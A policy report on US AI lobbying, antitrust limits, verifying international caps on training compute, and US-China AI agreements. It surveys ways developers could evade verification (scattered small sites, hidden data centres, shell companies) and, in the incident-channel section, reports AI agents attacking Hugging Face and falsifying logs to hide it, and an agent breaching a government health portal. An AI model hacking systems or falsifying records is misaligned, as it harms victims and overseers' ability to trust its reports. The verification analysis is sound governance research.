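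On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), it is to consult companies and the public and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, which would be about the start of February 2027. The force is supposed to keep the United States in the lead, a goal that doesn't obviously encourage restraint. Crowell & Moring contrast the AI Responsibility Accord's light approach with Trump's June order, which set up voluntary government scrutiny of models before release.

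### Lobbying, investors and antitrust law

Baker and colleagues cite reporting that technology lobbyists turned Congress away from regulation by arguing that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China. They add that the Chinese government also retreated from stricter proposals, amid discussion there that failing to develop was the greatest danger. Companies in each country can thus point to the other as a reason to avoid limits at home.

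The companies don't all lobby for the same policies. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a Californian safety bill that Anthropic cautiously supported after amendments, and the governor vetoed it. In 2025 investors and technology executives, including OpenAI's president, launched a campaign fund of more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group on the other side. By September 2026 OpenAI was calling for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. Amodei's proposed waiting period would also be mandatory. Such rules would be just as binding on large companies even if, as rivals may suspect, those companies want rules that smaller ones can't afford to follow. Rumsfeld had the same suspicion about the chemical industry.

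Investors can make restraint harder for managers who want it. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft and other investors pressed for his return, and he was back within five days. The dispute was not clearly about safety, but a board designed to put the company's mission above profit could not enforce its decision to remove the chief executive.

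Anthropic now has public shareholders too. It warned them in its prospectus about the cost of safety, which gives its managers some protection if shareholders object to that cost. Investors reacted calmly to a six-week delay, but that doesn't show how they would react to a six-month one.

Antitrust law makes it risky for companies to solve the problem by agreeing among themselves. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and competitors who jointly agreed to delay their products could well break it. Good intentions are not a sufficient defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that an engineers' society could not justify its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. In 2019 the Justice Department investigated four carmakers that had agreed with California on stricter emissions limits than the federal government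 wanted. It dropped the case without charges some months later, but the investigation was a warning to other companies.

Companies have safer options. They may lobby jointly for a law, share some safety research and help write testing standards, provided they don't use these activities as a cover for limiting competition. Each may also decide independently to pause or to match a rival's public pledge, although a court might infer a secret agreement if their signals to each other were too specific. This may be one reason companies write their policies as responses to rivals' actions rather than as joint promises, though none of them says so.

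The government could remove much of the antitrust risk. Congress could pass an exemption, or order all developers to wait, so that they would need no agreement. The Defense Production Act already lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. An informal request from the White House would give much weaker protection, and the accord alone probably wouldn't cover a joint pause.

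### What a foreign government could infer

A foreign government could reasonably conclude that American AI companies can stop large projects quickly when their leaders decide to. It could also believe the companies' claim that their restraint depends on what their rivals do, because their policies, lobbying and proposals for common rules are mostly consistent with it. The companies would probably resist a binding limit less if it covered everyone who might overtake them. That includes Chinese laboratories, so a limit that the United States imposed alone would meet the strongest resistance.

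The record is weak evidence of what the companies would do if much more were at stake. Most of the known pauses lasted weeks, and the companies themselves decided when to end them. None has had to give up a breakthrough that would put it permanently ahead. Suppose a foreign government thinks a cautious company would have a 90 percent chance of announcing a delay like Anthropic's, and a company that mainly wants good publicity would have a 60 percent chance. If the government initially considered the two kinds of company equally likely, the announcement should raise its confidence that the company is cautious only from 50 to 60 percent.

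A rival could not conclude from a company's announced pause that the company has no hidden training run, or that it fully understands what its own systems are doing. A voluntary pause also does not show that Washington would enforce one, since the companies acted without an order and the president had rejected a slowdown. A joint pause by all the leading American companies would reveal more about the government's position. Antitrust law makes such a pause risky without official support, so a rival could infer that the government had at least agreed to tolerate it.

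American officials can infer even less about Chinese companies. Their 2024 commitments included no promise to stop, and they have published less about their safety practices. If one of them announced a pause, American officials would have trouble telling whether the company had chosen it or the Communist Party had ordered it. That might not matter much for a treaty, as long as someone could confirm that the computers had stopped.

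## What could be verified inside private data centres

No agreement yet lets foreign inspectors into a company's AI data centre, so the evidence on what they could verify there comes from engineering studies and a few small prototypes. Suppose, for example, that the United States and China agree that no developer in either country may train a model with more than 10^26 operations.

The Nvidia H100, which researchers use as a standard unit for AI chips, can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If training uses 40 percent of that capacity, a run that reaches the cap takes about 70 million chip-hours. A company could finish it in a month with 100,000 chips, or in just under ten months with 10,000. To enforce the cap, inspectors would have to locate the chips, identify their users, check what those users say they did, and search for undeclared chips.

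### Locating the chips

Inspectors could start at the few factories that make advanced chips and the high-bandwidth memory used with them. Only three companies make this memory: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre. If tracking failed, governments could halt production by closing the plants, since there are so few.

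Chips already sold are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten, who cite these figures, think researchers could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Those million chips could break the cap in three days if gathered in one place, though they probably belong to many different owners. Even when the owner is known, the chips' location often isn't. Epoch AI has matched only 15 percent of the chips to particular buildings, although it looked only for large buildings.

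*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how inspectors could confirm where known chips are by visiting data centres, counting the chips and leaving cameras behind. This could begin at once if governments and companies let the inspectors in.

Alternatively, a server at a known place could check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within five milliseconds is at most 500 kilometres away. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make another machine reply instead. This method requires either new chips or a second processor beside each old one, as well as better protection against tampering. Neither method helps with chips that smugglers moved before the first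 count.

### Finding out who uses them

Many developers rent computing power from cloud companies. A cloud company knows who pays, how many chips each customer rents and for how long, though it usually can't see what the customer is computing. It already keeps these records for billing, so passing them to a regulator would take little extra work. The obstacle is mostly legal. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to check the identity of foreign customers and report any that train large models.

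Suppose a developer rents 14 million chip-hours from each of five cloud companies in five countries. Each company sees enough use for only 2 × 10^25 operations, well below the cap. Only somebody with all five sets of records could discover the violation, and the developer could make that harder by renting through shell companies. Splitting the work would make it less efficient, because chips at different sites exchange data slowly.

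A treaty would also have to specify whether the cap applies to the developer or to the chips' location. If it applied only to the location, an American company could avoid it by training its model in a country outside the agreement. If it applied to the developer, the US government would need records from foreign cloud companies, which might refuse to provide them. The largest cloud companies are American or Chinese, so the two governments could monitor much of the world's rented computing power through domestic companies.

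Researchers have paid little attention to this problem. Only two of the eight verification proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include identity checks on cloud customers, and one would restrict cloud access for countries outside the agreement.

### Checking what the chips did

A data centre with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours a year. A forbidden run would use 8 percent of them, so to rule one out the company would have to account convincingly for at least 92 percent. In a country with ten million chips, the same run would use less than a tenth of a percent of the chip-hours. National totals are therefore far too coarse to detect it, and inspectors need evidence from each site.

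Baker and colleagues propose six layers of such evidence. They think that each layer, fully developed, could verify compliance by itself.

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Security features in chips** | The chip keeps a protected record of what it runs. | Some features already exist. | A supplier or a skilled attacker might tamper with them, and older chips may need replacing. |
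| **Network taps** | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work. | Prototypes. | Both sides must be able to trust the device. |
| **Sensors** | Power meters and similar instruments estimate how much the chips computed. | Unsolved technical problems. | Inspectors also need a secure place to rerun samples of the work. |
| **Whistleblower programmes** | Staff report violations. | Could start soon. | The people who know may be few and loyal. |
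| **Interviews** | Inspectors question staff. | Could start soon. | Staff may lie. |
| **National intelligence** | Agencies use informants and intercepted messages. | Already in use. | Other countries can't easily check the evidence. |

Only the first three layers could measure the computing in a training run, and Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around them until engineers make substantial progress. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly calls controls built into hardware "unevenly mature in practice". Some chips can already prove to an outsider that they are genuine and have the latest security updates, according to the talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*. This is useful against ordinary criminals, but verification under a treaty has to withstand governments that try to cheat.

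A cheaper idea is to restrict what the chips can do. When a company trains a large model, it runs many copies on different groups of chips, and the copies constantly exchange corrections. Copies that answer customers' questions don't need to communicate with one another. Limiting traffic between groups of chips could therefore block large training runs without interrupting service to customers.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested a proposed limit of one megabyte a second on traffic between machines, using two machines with two chips each. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the machines, while answering text requests sent about 10 kilobytes. Generating images came closest to the limit, peaking at around 0.7 megabytes a second. They then tried to evade the limit with DiLoCo, a method in which copies of a model train separately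 and exchange results only occasionally. This cut total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but each exchange still caused a burst at least 150 times the limit, which the monitor detected.

By one estimate, engineers could install simple monitors with a couple of weeks' work. But a company could easily falsify the readings, because in this version the monitoring software runs on the company's own machines. The limit on exchanges between copies of a model might also miss reinforcement learning, which consists largely of generating answers and needs fewer exchanges. And a test on four chips can't show how the method would work on 100,000.

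Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two larger trials that have begun. Amodo, an engineering firm, is building a system that reruns work from a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The start-up Lucid Computing is testing methods on H100 servers. A government-funded team tries to defeat those methods and publishes both the failures and the successes. Amodo gives no results for either trial.

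### Confirming a claim without seeing the model

A company could let inspectors check its work without showing them its models. The usual tool is a hash, a short code calculated from a file. Changing one letter of the file changes the whole code, and nobody can work back from the code to the file. The company gives inspectors the codes as it works. Months later, the inspectors pick some at random, and the company has to produce the matching files. It can't invent a file afterwards, because the code would not match.

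The company puts its files into a sealed computer, which repeats the company's computation and reports only whether the results match, so the inspectors never read the files. To check a training run, the computer could start from one saved version of the model, repeat a short stretch of training and check whether the result matches the next saved version. The inspectors would learn how much computing the run took but nothing about how the model works.

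Inspectors would only have to repeat a random sample of a company's computations. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate that 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of exposing a company that misreports one record in a thousand, however many records it has. They propose putting a device on every cable between the data centre and the outside world to calculate codes that fingerprint the data passing through. An optical splitter would show the company everything the device sends to the inspectors, so the company could be sure that only codes were getting out.

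This device is still a design. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The device would make the results of a secret training run hard to smuggle out if guards kept other means of communication out of the building, but it would not directly stop the run. Chips don't always produce exactly the same result twice, so the sealed computer has to tolerate small differences, and a cheat might hide information in them.

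Both sides have to trust the sealed computer. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose special hardware in each data centre and a separate data centre that both sides have examined. They conclude that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing today, but that states could after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart call a mutually trusted facility "a tall order".

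In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes having separately sourced machines repeat each calculation and compare answers, so that neither side has to trust the other's chips. He aims for the whole system to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. For 100,000 chips at $25,000 each, 1 percent would be $25 million. Nobody has yet built the system, so its actual cost is unknown.

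Lawfare reports that the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic ran code on private data from more than one organisation, after all three had inspected the code. This worked between parties that trust each other, but rival states would put much more effort into breaking such a system.

### Searching for undeclared sites

These checks cover only chips that inspectors know about. In the online discussion *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, Cankaya agrees that his system would fail if a government and its companies could build data centres in secret. He considers this problem very important but more political than technical.

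*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists five methods that a state can use without the other side's permission. It can study satellite images, encourage whistleblowers, monitor electricity use, examine customs records and follow large payments. Each method has a weakness. For example, a government could put a data centre underground or inside a power plant, or buy chips through shell companies.

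Satellites are good at detecting large data centres. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten report that one image-sorting program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. The cooling units for 1,000 chips look like those on a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit inside a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a government hides its sites, nobody could rule out even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

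*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) finds that power and cooling would be manageable in a data centre hidden on the seabed, but repairs would not. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 chips, training was interrupted about every three hours, and many common faults require a technician to unplug and clean parts by hand. The paper argues that only a rich state willing to accept heavy costs and delays would try it, and that an underground or disguised site on land is more likely.

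A developer could also divide the chips among many small sites. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated a developer that keeps at most 16 H100s, or their equivalent, at each site and connects the sites through ordinary internet lines. The results depend heavily on how low the cap is:

| Cap on training | Small sites needed | Cost of hardware |
|---|---|---|
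| **10^24 operations** | 2 | $1.6 million |
| **10^25 operations** | 34 | $31 million |
| **10^26 operations** | 4,706 | $3.8 billion |

Rahman estimates that the scattered run at 10^26 operations would also produce a model only as good as one trained efficiently in a single place with 2.1 × 10^25, about a fifth as many. So the sample cap would be expensive to evade in this way, while almost any technology company could evade a cap of 10^24. The larger figures are uncertain because the simulation extrapolates from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model to as many as 250 times that number.

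Rahman expects little from monitoring internet traffic, since sites can disguise their traffic and need no more bandwidth than a household. Chip registers, whistleblowers and inspections seem more promising to him. Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to hunting for buildings, partly because scattered sites could act as one data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that the search for hidden sites would be the first part of verification to fail as the cap was lowered. These researchers differ more in emphasis than in substance, and are fairly confident about verification at large, known data centres but much less so at small, hidden ones.

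### What private ownership changes

Private ownership helps inspectors most in cases of involuntary defection, when a company cheats without its government's approval. Selling a chip leaves records with the seller, the buyer, the shipping company and often a bank, which is partly why Epoch AI could trace so many chips from public information. A government that wanted to comply could order its companies to produce the records that aren't public. But if it were cheating together with its companies, the case Cankaya designs for, it could help them forge the records.

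Financial auditors might notice a secret training run, especially at a smaller company. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, the 70 million chip-hours in a forbidden run are worth $140 million. That is 14 percent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $1 billion, but less than 0.3 percent for one with $50 billion. A cloud company's customers might also notice if it suddenly had 100,000 fewer chips to rent.

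Governments can also pay companies' employees to report violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers between 10 and 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information. According to Wasil and colleagues, three insiders received $83 million for exposing the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch, which settled for $415 million. A similar programme for AI would work best in the United States, where the law already protects some whistleblowers.

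Companies might even want verification if it let them sell more. Baker and colleagues point out that the US government bans exports of the best chips to whole countries because it can't tell how buyers will use them. Checks on how each chip is used could replace some of these bans, which would give American chipmakers more customers.

Inspectors in a private data centre could see trade secrets and customers' data, which the company may have a legal duty to protect. Hashes and sealed computers are meant to prevent this, but they aren't ready. Scher and Thiergart note that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. An early agreement would therefore probably expose more of a company's secrets than a later one.

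Staff changing jobs weakens a cap on computing less than it weakens other rules, because an engineer can't take 100,000 chips to a new employer. Engineers can still bring knowledge of how to train a model with fewer operations, which would let the new employer build a stronger model while staying under the cap. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would monitor where AI researchers work. Such monitoring would be hard for free societies to accept and hard to enforce across borders.

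Open-weight models cause a different problem, because a developer can start from a published model and avoid most of the cost of training. Suppose one company publishes a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, and a second company trains it further with 6 × 10^25. Neither company has broken the cap, but the total of 1.1 × 10^26 operations exceeds it. A treaty could count both stages together, but inspectors would have to establish which model the second company started from. According to Rahman, the later stages are also easier to spread over small sites.

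Publishing a model makes it easier to check how much computation its training used. A common estimate of the number of operations is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the small pieces of text on which the model trained. Anybody can count the parameters in a published model. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. But the token count comes from Meta, and the model's files don't prove it.

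### Whether AI offers anything to count

Sceptics such as Dodge and Hochberg doubt that anyone can verify a treaty on AI. Arms inspectors could count missiles because each was a separate object with a known purpose, but an AI model is not a separate object and has no single purpose. The chips that train it can also be used to run film recommendation systems.

A common argument is that inspectors can count the chips, because a few factories make most of them and 100,000 chips need as much electricity as a town. Under a general cap, the purpose of each run doesn't matter.

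The sceptics' better argument is that inspectors may soon learn very little from the number of operations. Rahman cites an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed to train a given model by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.2 × 10^24 in four years, which 100 chips could perform in a year. Those chips would fit in a container that no satellite can recognise. A government trying to keep such models out of reach would have to keep lowering the cap on operations until the cap became unenforceable.

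A treaty might slow the decline in the computing power needed to train a given model, because researchers need computing power to test new methods. Rahman assumes that under a very strict agreement, training efficiency would improve by only 50 percent a year. The same model would then take about 2 × 10^25 operations after four years, and a developer with 800 chips would need two years to train it. Such a training run would still be hard to detect, but the slower progress would give governments more time. The argument from the concentration of chips therefore holds for the next few years and for the largest models, but weakens after that. It would help if states used the time to agree on something better than a count of operations.

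No method would remove all doubt, and engineers can't decide how much doubt is acceptable. In 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. According to War on the Rocks, both numbers were political judgements about acceptable uncertainty, not seismological findings. The two sides gave up on a complete ban and signed a treaty that still allowed tests underground, where they were hardest to detect. With the sample cap, governments would have to decide whether to accept the risk of a hidden site of 4,000 chips, which could break the cap in about two years.

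The parties to an agreement would have to decide in advance how to treat an unexplained result. A record that fails to match may mean that a company cheated, but it could also come from a faulty memory chip or a bug in the inspectors' software. Cankaya warns that an agreement will collapse if each side treats every error as a violation, and that it will deter nobody if companies that cheat can always blame a technical fault. He proposes investigating in agreed stages, each requiring the company to disclose more.

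### Which promises are easiest to check

A promise not to sell a new model is the easiest to verify. A promise to switch off a known data centre is also fairly easy to verify, because inspectors can watch the power supply without knowing anything about the company's software. A complete halt is therefore simpler to verify than a cap, although the company would lose all the income from the chips there.

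To verify a cap on large training runs, inspectors today could count chips, interview staff and look for large undeclared sites. This might catch a company using 100,000 chips but probably not one using 5,000. Harack and colleagues envisage five years of work that, if it succeeds, would also let inspectors check the records of known data centres without learning trade secrets. Even then, lower caps would be much harder to verify.

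Rules on deployment vary more in how easily they can be verified. A company could show that it keeps a model in a few guarded data centres, and inspectors could then monitor its use there. But Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors would have to know about every copy, which is impossible once a company has published the weights. A promise not to use a model inside the company is also hard to check. Cankaya thinks the hardest violation to detect is a company secretly using an approved model for a forbidden purpose, since the chips, the model and the amount of computing all look normal.

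A promise not to pursue certain research would be even harder to verify, because the experiments may be small and the result may be only an idea. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how inspectors might do it, and warns that studies of verification could also show people how to evade it.

Military use is the hardest to verify. Harack and colleagues rate rules on AI in weapons as verifiable only to a very limited extent today, and only to a limited extent after five years of serious effort. A drone can run a small model on board, without a data centre. Inspectors would have to examine the weapon's software, perhaps repeatedly, since an army can replace it in minutes. Private ownership makes little difference, because once a company has delivered the software, the armed forces control it and keep it secret.

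## What the United States and China have agreed about AI

American and Chinese leaders have made their most definite promises about military uses of AI, which would be the hardest uses for inspectors to check. Between November 2024 and November 2026 they twice said that humans should stay in charge of grave military decisions. They also started a dialogue about the risks of AI and agreed to create a channel for warning each other about incidents, but none of these steps limits what companies may build.

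| Date | What they agreed | Whose conduct it governs | How anyone could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| **November 2024** | Humans keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. | Leaders and armed forces | No agreed method |
| **September 2026** | A dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. | Officials | Whether the meetings take place |
| **September 2026** | A channel for communicating about AI incidents. | Officials, who depend on companies for information | Whether warnings arrive about incidents that later become public |
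| **November 2026** | No major military operation without a human involved, by the American account. | Armed forces | No agreed method |

### Human control of nuclear weapons

President Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Peru in November 2024, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. They affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House statement quoted in the Slovak newspaper Pravda's *O jadrových zbraniach by nemala rozhodovať umelá inteligencia*. They also said that armed forces should develop AI prudently and responsibly.

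The United States had already made the first of these promises on its own in 2022, so repeating it required no change in policy. China had not made it publicly before, but it's hard to imagine a Chinese leader wanting to give that decision to a machine. The promise therefore probably matched what both governments already intended to do.

Checking the promise would require examining nuclear command systems, which are among the most secret things either country has. Even then, an inspector might not learn much, because a president who has ten minutes to respond to an AI system's warning of incoming missiles is formally in control, but the system has largely shaped his choice. The promise is believable mainly because neither leader has an obvious reason to break it.

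### The dialogue of 2026

The two governments held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but reached no substantive agreement. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's North America department led the Chinese side, while the agencies that deal with technology companies played a supporting role. It infers that Beijing saw the talks largely as a way to steady relations with Washington. The Chinese delegation also used the talks to object to American chip controls.

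More than two years passed without another round of talks, as Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University points out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two leaders agreed that their governments would resume talks on AI. Xinhua reported the Chinese announcement in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

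After Xi visited Washington that September, each government issued a list of results. The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", a next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House's version, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), is almost the same but calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, the name Trump prefers.

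The White House also claimed that both leaders had agreed to use the new name. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected "the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The name matters little, but the two governments still gave different accounts of whether they had agreed on it. They could easily disagree about a limit on their companies too if they recorded it only in two separate texts.

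The dialogue is easy to check but restrains nobody, because a government can break a promise to exchange views only by staying away. It could still become useful. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that on 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would come closer to the companies' own work than anything in the September texts, but it would not oblige anyone to test a model. Companies also do much of that testing themselves, on models they own. Washington can share its own methods freely, but it would need a company's consent or a legal order to share that company's methods.

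### The understanding in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing the agreement in two ways: that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

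These promises are quite different, because only the first would forbid a ship's AI from choosing by itself which incoming drones to shoot down. Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm every strike. If an AI system picked a thousand targets and an officer approved the list with one signature, each government could decide for itself whether that approval was enough.

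VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the understanding. The Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), says Xi called for coordination to keep AI "always" under human control, but it does not specifically mention armed forces. If China later acted against Bessent's version, it could deny having agreed to it.

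The leaders did put another military statement in writing. On the same day, China, Russia and the United States issued a joint declaration that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought (Global Times, 2026, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*). AI may have been missing from the declaration only because Russia had no part in the understanding, but Washington and Beijing could have published two sentences of their own. As of 28 November, neither had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

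Trump said on 20 November that he and Xi would also "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be or when anyone would negotiate them. At the summit, Trump had opposed "any form of globalist regulation". He may mean that he would accept rules agreed with Xi but not rules from an international body. Until one of the governments publishes details, companies cannot know whether the guardrails would apply to them.

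### Promises about armies and promises about companies

The American and Chinese leaders have described two limits on conduct, and both apply to armed forces. Their governments have agreed only to talk about companies' AI models. Governments seem to find it easier to promise restraint by their armed forces than by their companies. A president can order a general to keep a human involved without asking Congress, and the order doesn't reduce any company's sales.

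But the military promises also required very little of either government. Neither has announced that it is giving up a weapon or changing a plan because of them. States are also reluctant to accept military limits that would require a real sacrifice. For example, talks at the United Nations on autonomous weapons ran from 2014 to 2025 without producing a binding limit. A fair test would compare a military promise with a commercial one that required a similar sacrifice, and the United States and China have made neither.

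The US government also gives its companies orders when it thinks this will help it compete. It decides which chips Nvidia may sell to China, and KJZZ reports that Trump threatened to penalise companies that build data centres abroad. Such penalties would also make it harder for American companies to evade a training cap by moving abroad. A government that can do these things could probably enforce at least some limits agreed with China, if it wanted to.

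That is weak evidence that the will of governments matters more than who owns the technology. It consists of only two statements about armed forces and two arrangements for talks, all from the past two years, and neither government has yet had to keep any of them when it would have preferred not to.

Other countries have tried to cover private companies in a treaty on AI, but left each government to decide how. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Under Article 3, a government must apply the convention's rules to its own authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other private actors, it must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose. Each government declares whether it will apply the convention's rules to these actors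 or take "other appropriate measures", and can amend its declaration at any time.

The United States had reportedly wanted to leave companies out unless a country chose to include them, while the European Union wanted them covered. Under the compromise, one country could pass a law with heavy fines, another could publish guidance, and both could claim to have complied. This may be tolerable in a human rights treaty, because the people who suffer from weak rules mostly live in the country that wrote them. A limit on dangerous models could not work that way, since China would bear some of the risk if the United States chose to publish guidance.

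The convention also excludes national defence. Its members made firm promises about civilian public authorities, and the United States and China have made vague promises about their armed forces, but neither group has accepted a precise common rule for private companies.

### What a warning channel needs

The incident channel is the measure agreed by the two governments that depends most on companies. Officials would use it to warn each other, but they can pass on only what they know, and the company whose model causes an incident will usually know first.

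Hugging Face was attacked in July 2026. VOA, a broadcaster funded by the US government, cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. According to OpenAI's own report, the attack took place on 11–13 July, and the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. If the agents had broken into a Chinese platform instead, the US government would have had nothing to tell the Chinese government for at least a week, while Chinese investigators examined an attack by an American company's software.

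The Chinese government might well have suspected the American government. A text from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy warns that governments could easily mistake such incidents for intentional escalation. Victims could also be foreign, since Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal.

Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist whom VOA interviewed, says both governments would first need to require their big AI companies to report serious incidents. Washington could use existing powers to demand some of this information, but that doesn't help with incidents it hasn't heard of. Under the September White House accord, each company's reports go to a committee of its own board. Anthropic has separately promised to warn the government faster about misuse.

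The nearest thing to a standing American duty to report AI incidents is in state law. Since January 2026, California has required frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The state may forward reports to the federal government but doesn't have to. In the Hugging Face case, 15 days from OpenAI's discovery would have ended on 4 August, more than three weeks after the attack began. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours.

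California's law might not have applied. It counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if somebody dies or is injured. It also covers some models that deceive their developers to escape control, but makes an exception for tests designed to bring out that behaviour. OpenAI's lawyers could have argued at length about whether an attack during a hacking test qualified.

China requires faster reporting of ordinary cybersecurity incidents. Since November 2025, most companies that run networks have had four hours to report a serious one, such as a leak of more than a million people's personal data. But the rules are mainly for organisations whose own networks or data are harmed, so a Chinese developer whose AI agent broke into an American hospital's network might reasonably conclude that it didn't have to report the incident.

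The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents require them to warn each other, and this was unclear in September (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Triolo suggests including any case of an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

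Triolo's threshold would produce many more warnings. American companies might, for example, discover 500 cases a year of agents entering systems without authorization, five of which cause serious harm. If Washington reported all 500, it would be warning Beijing more than once a day and giving it a detailed picture of American companies' weaknesses. If it reported only the five, Beijing would hear nothing about the others, including some that its own investigators had noticed and misunderstood. A threshold based on who the victim is might work better than one based on harm, because a break-in at a foreign power station warrants a warning even if it causes no damage.

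Triolo thinks each side would also need dedicated technical staff to answer calls, perhaps at its existing AI safety institutions or at a new regulator. The Commerce Department's testing centre has people who understand advanced models, but it was set up to test models rather than to handle emergencies. Both countries' emergency teams for ordinary cyberattacks work around the clock but know less about frontier AI. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, adds that a warning about nuclear command systems should reach the two leaders quickly, so the staff would need a direct route to them. On 19 November the two governments still had to settle the channel's details, according to *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, a report in the Brazilian magazine Veja.

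Any of the three steps can fail. If, to use invented figures, a company traces 80 percent of incidents in time and promptly reports 70 percent of those, and officials pass on 90 percent of the reports, the other government gets a timely warning about half the time. Two of the three steps involve the company, so a better telephone line between the governments would not help much.

The government receiving the warning must also believe it. In February 2023 China said a balloon over the United States was a civilian airship blown off course. The United States called it a spy balloon and shot it down, and China's defence minister then declined a call from his American counterpart. A government that launched a deliberate AI attack could use the channel to call it a company's accident, the kind of excuse Putnam warned about. The company's records could support an honest explanation, but they would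 be poor evidence if the agents had falsified them.

Nuclear accidents provide a useful precedent. When a state-owned reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government announced the accident only after Swedish instruments detected the fallout two days later. That September, governments concluded a convention on early notification, which requires states to report accidents that could spread dangerous radiation abroad, including those at private plants under their jurisdiction. Domestic reporting rules make this practical. For example, American reactor operators must tell their regulator within an hour of declaring an emergency.

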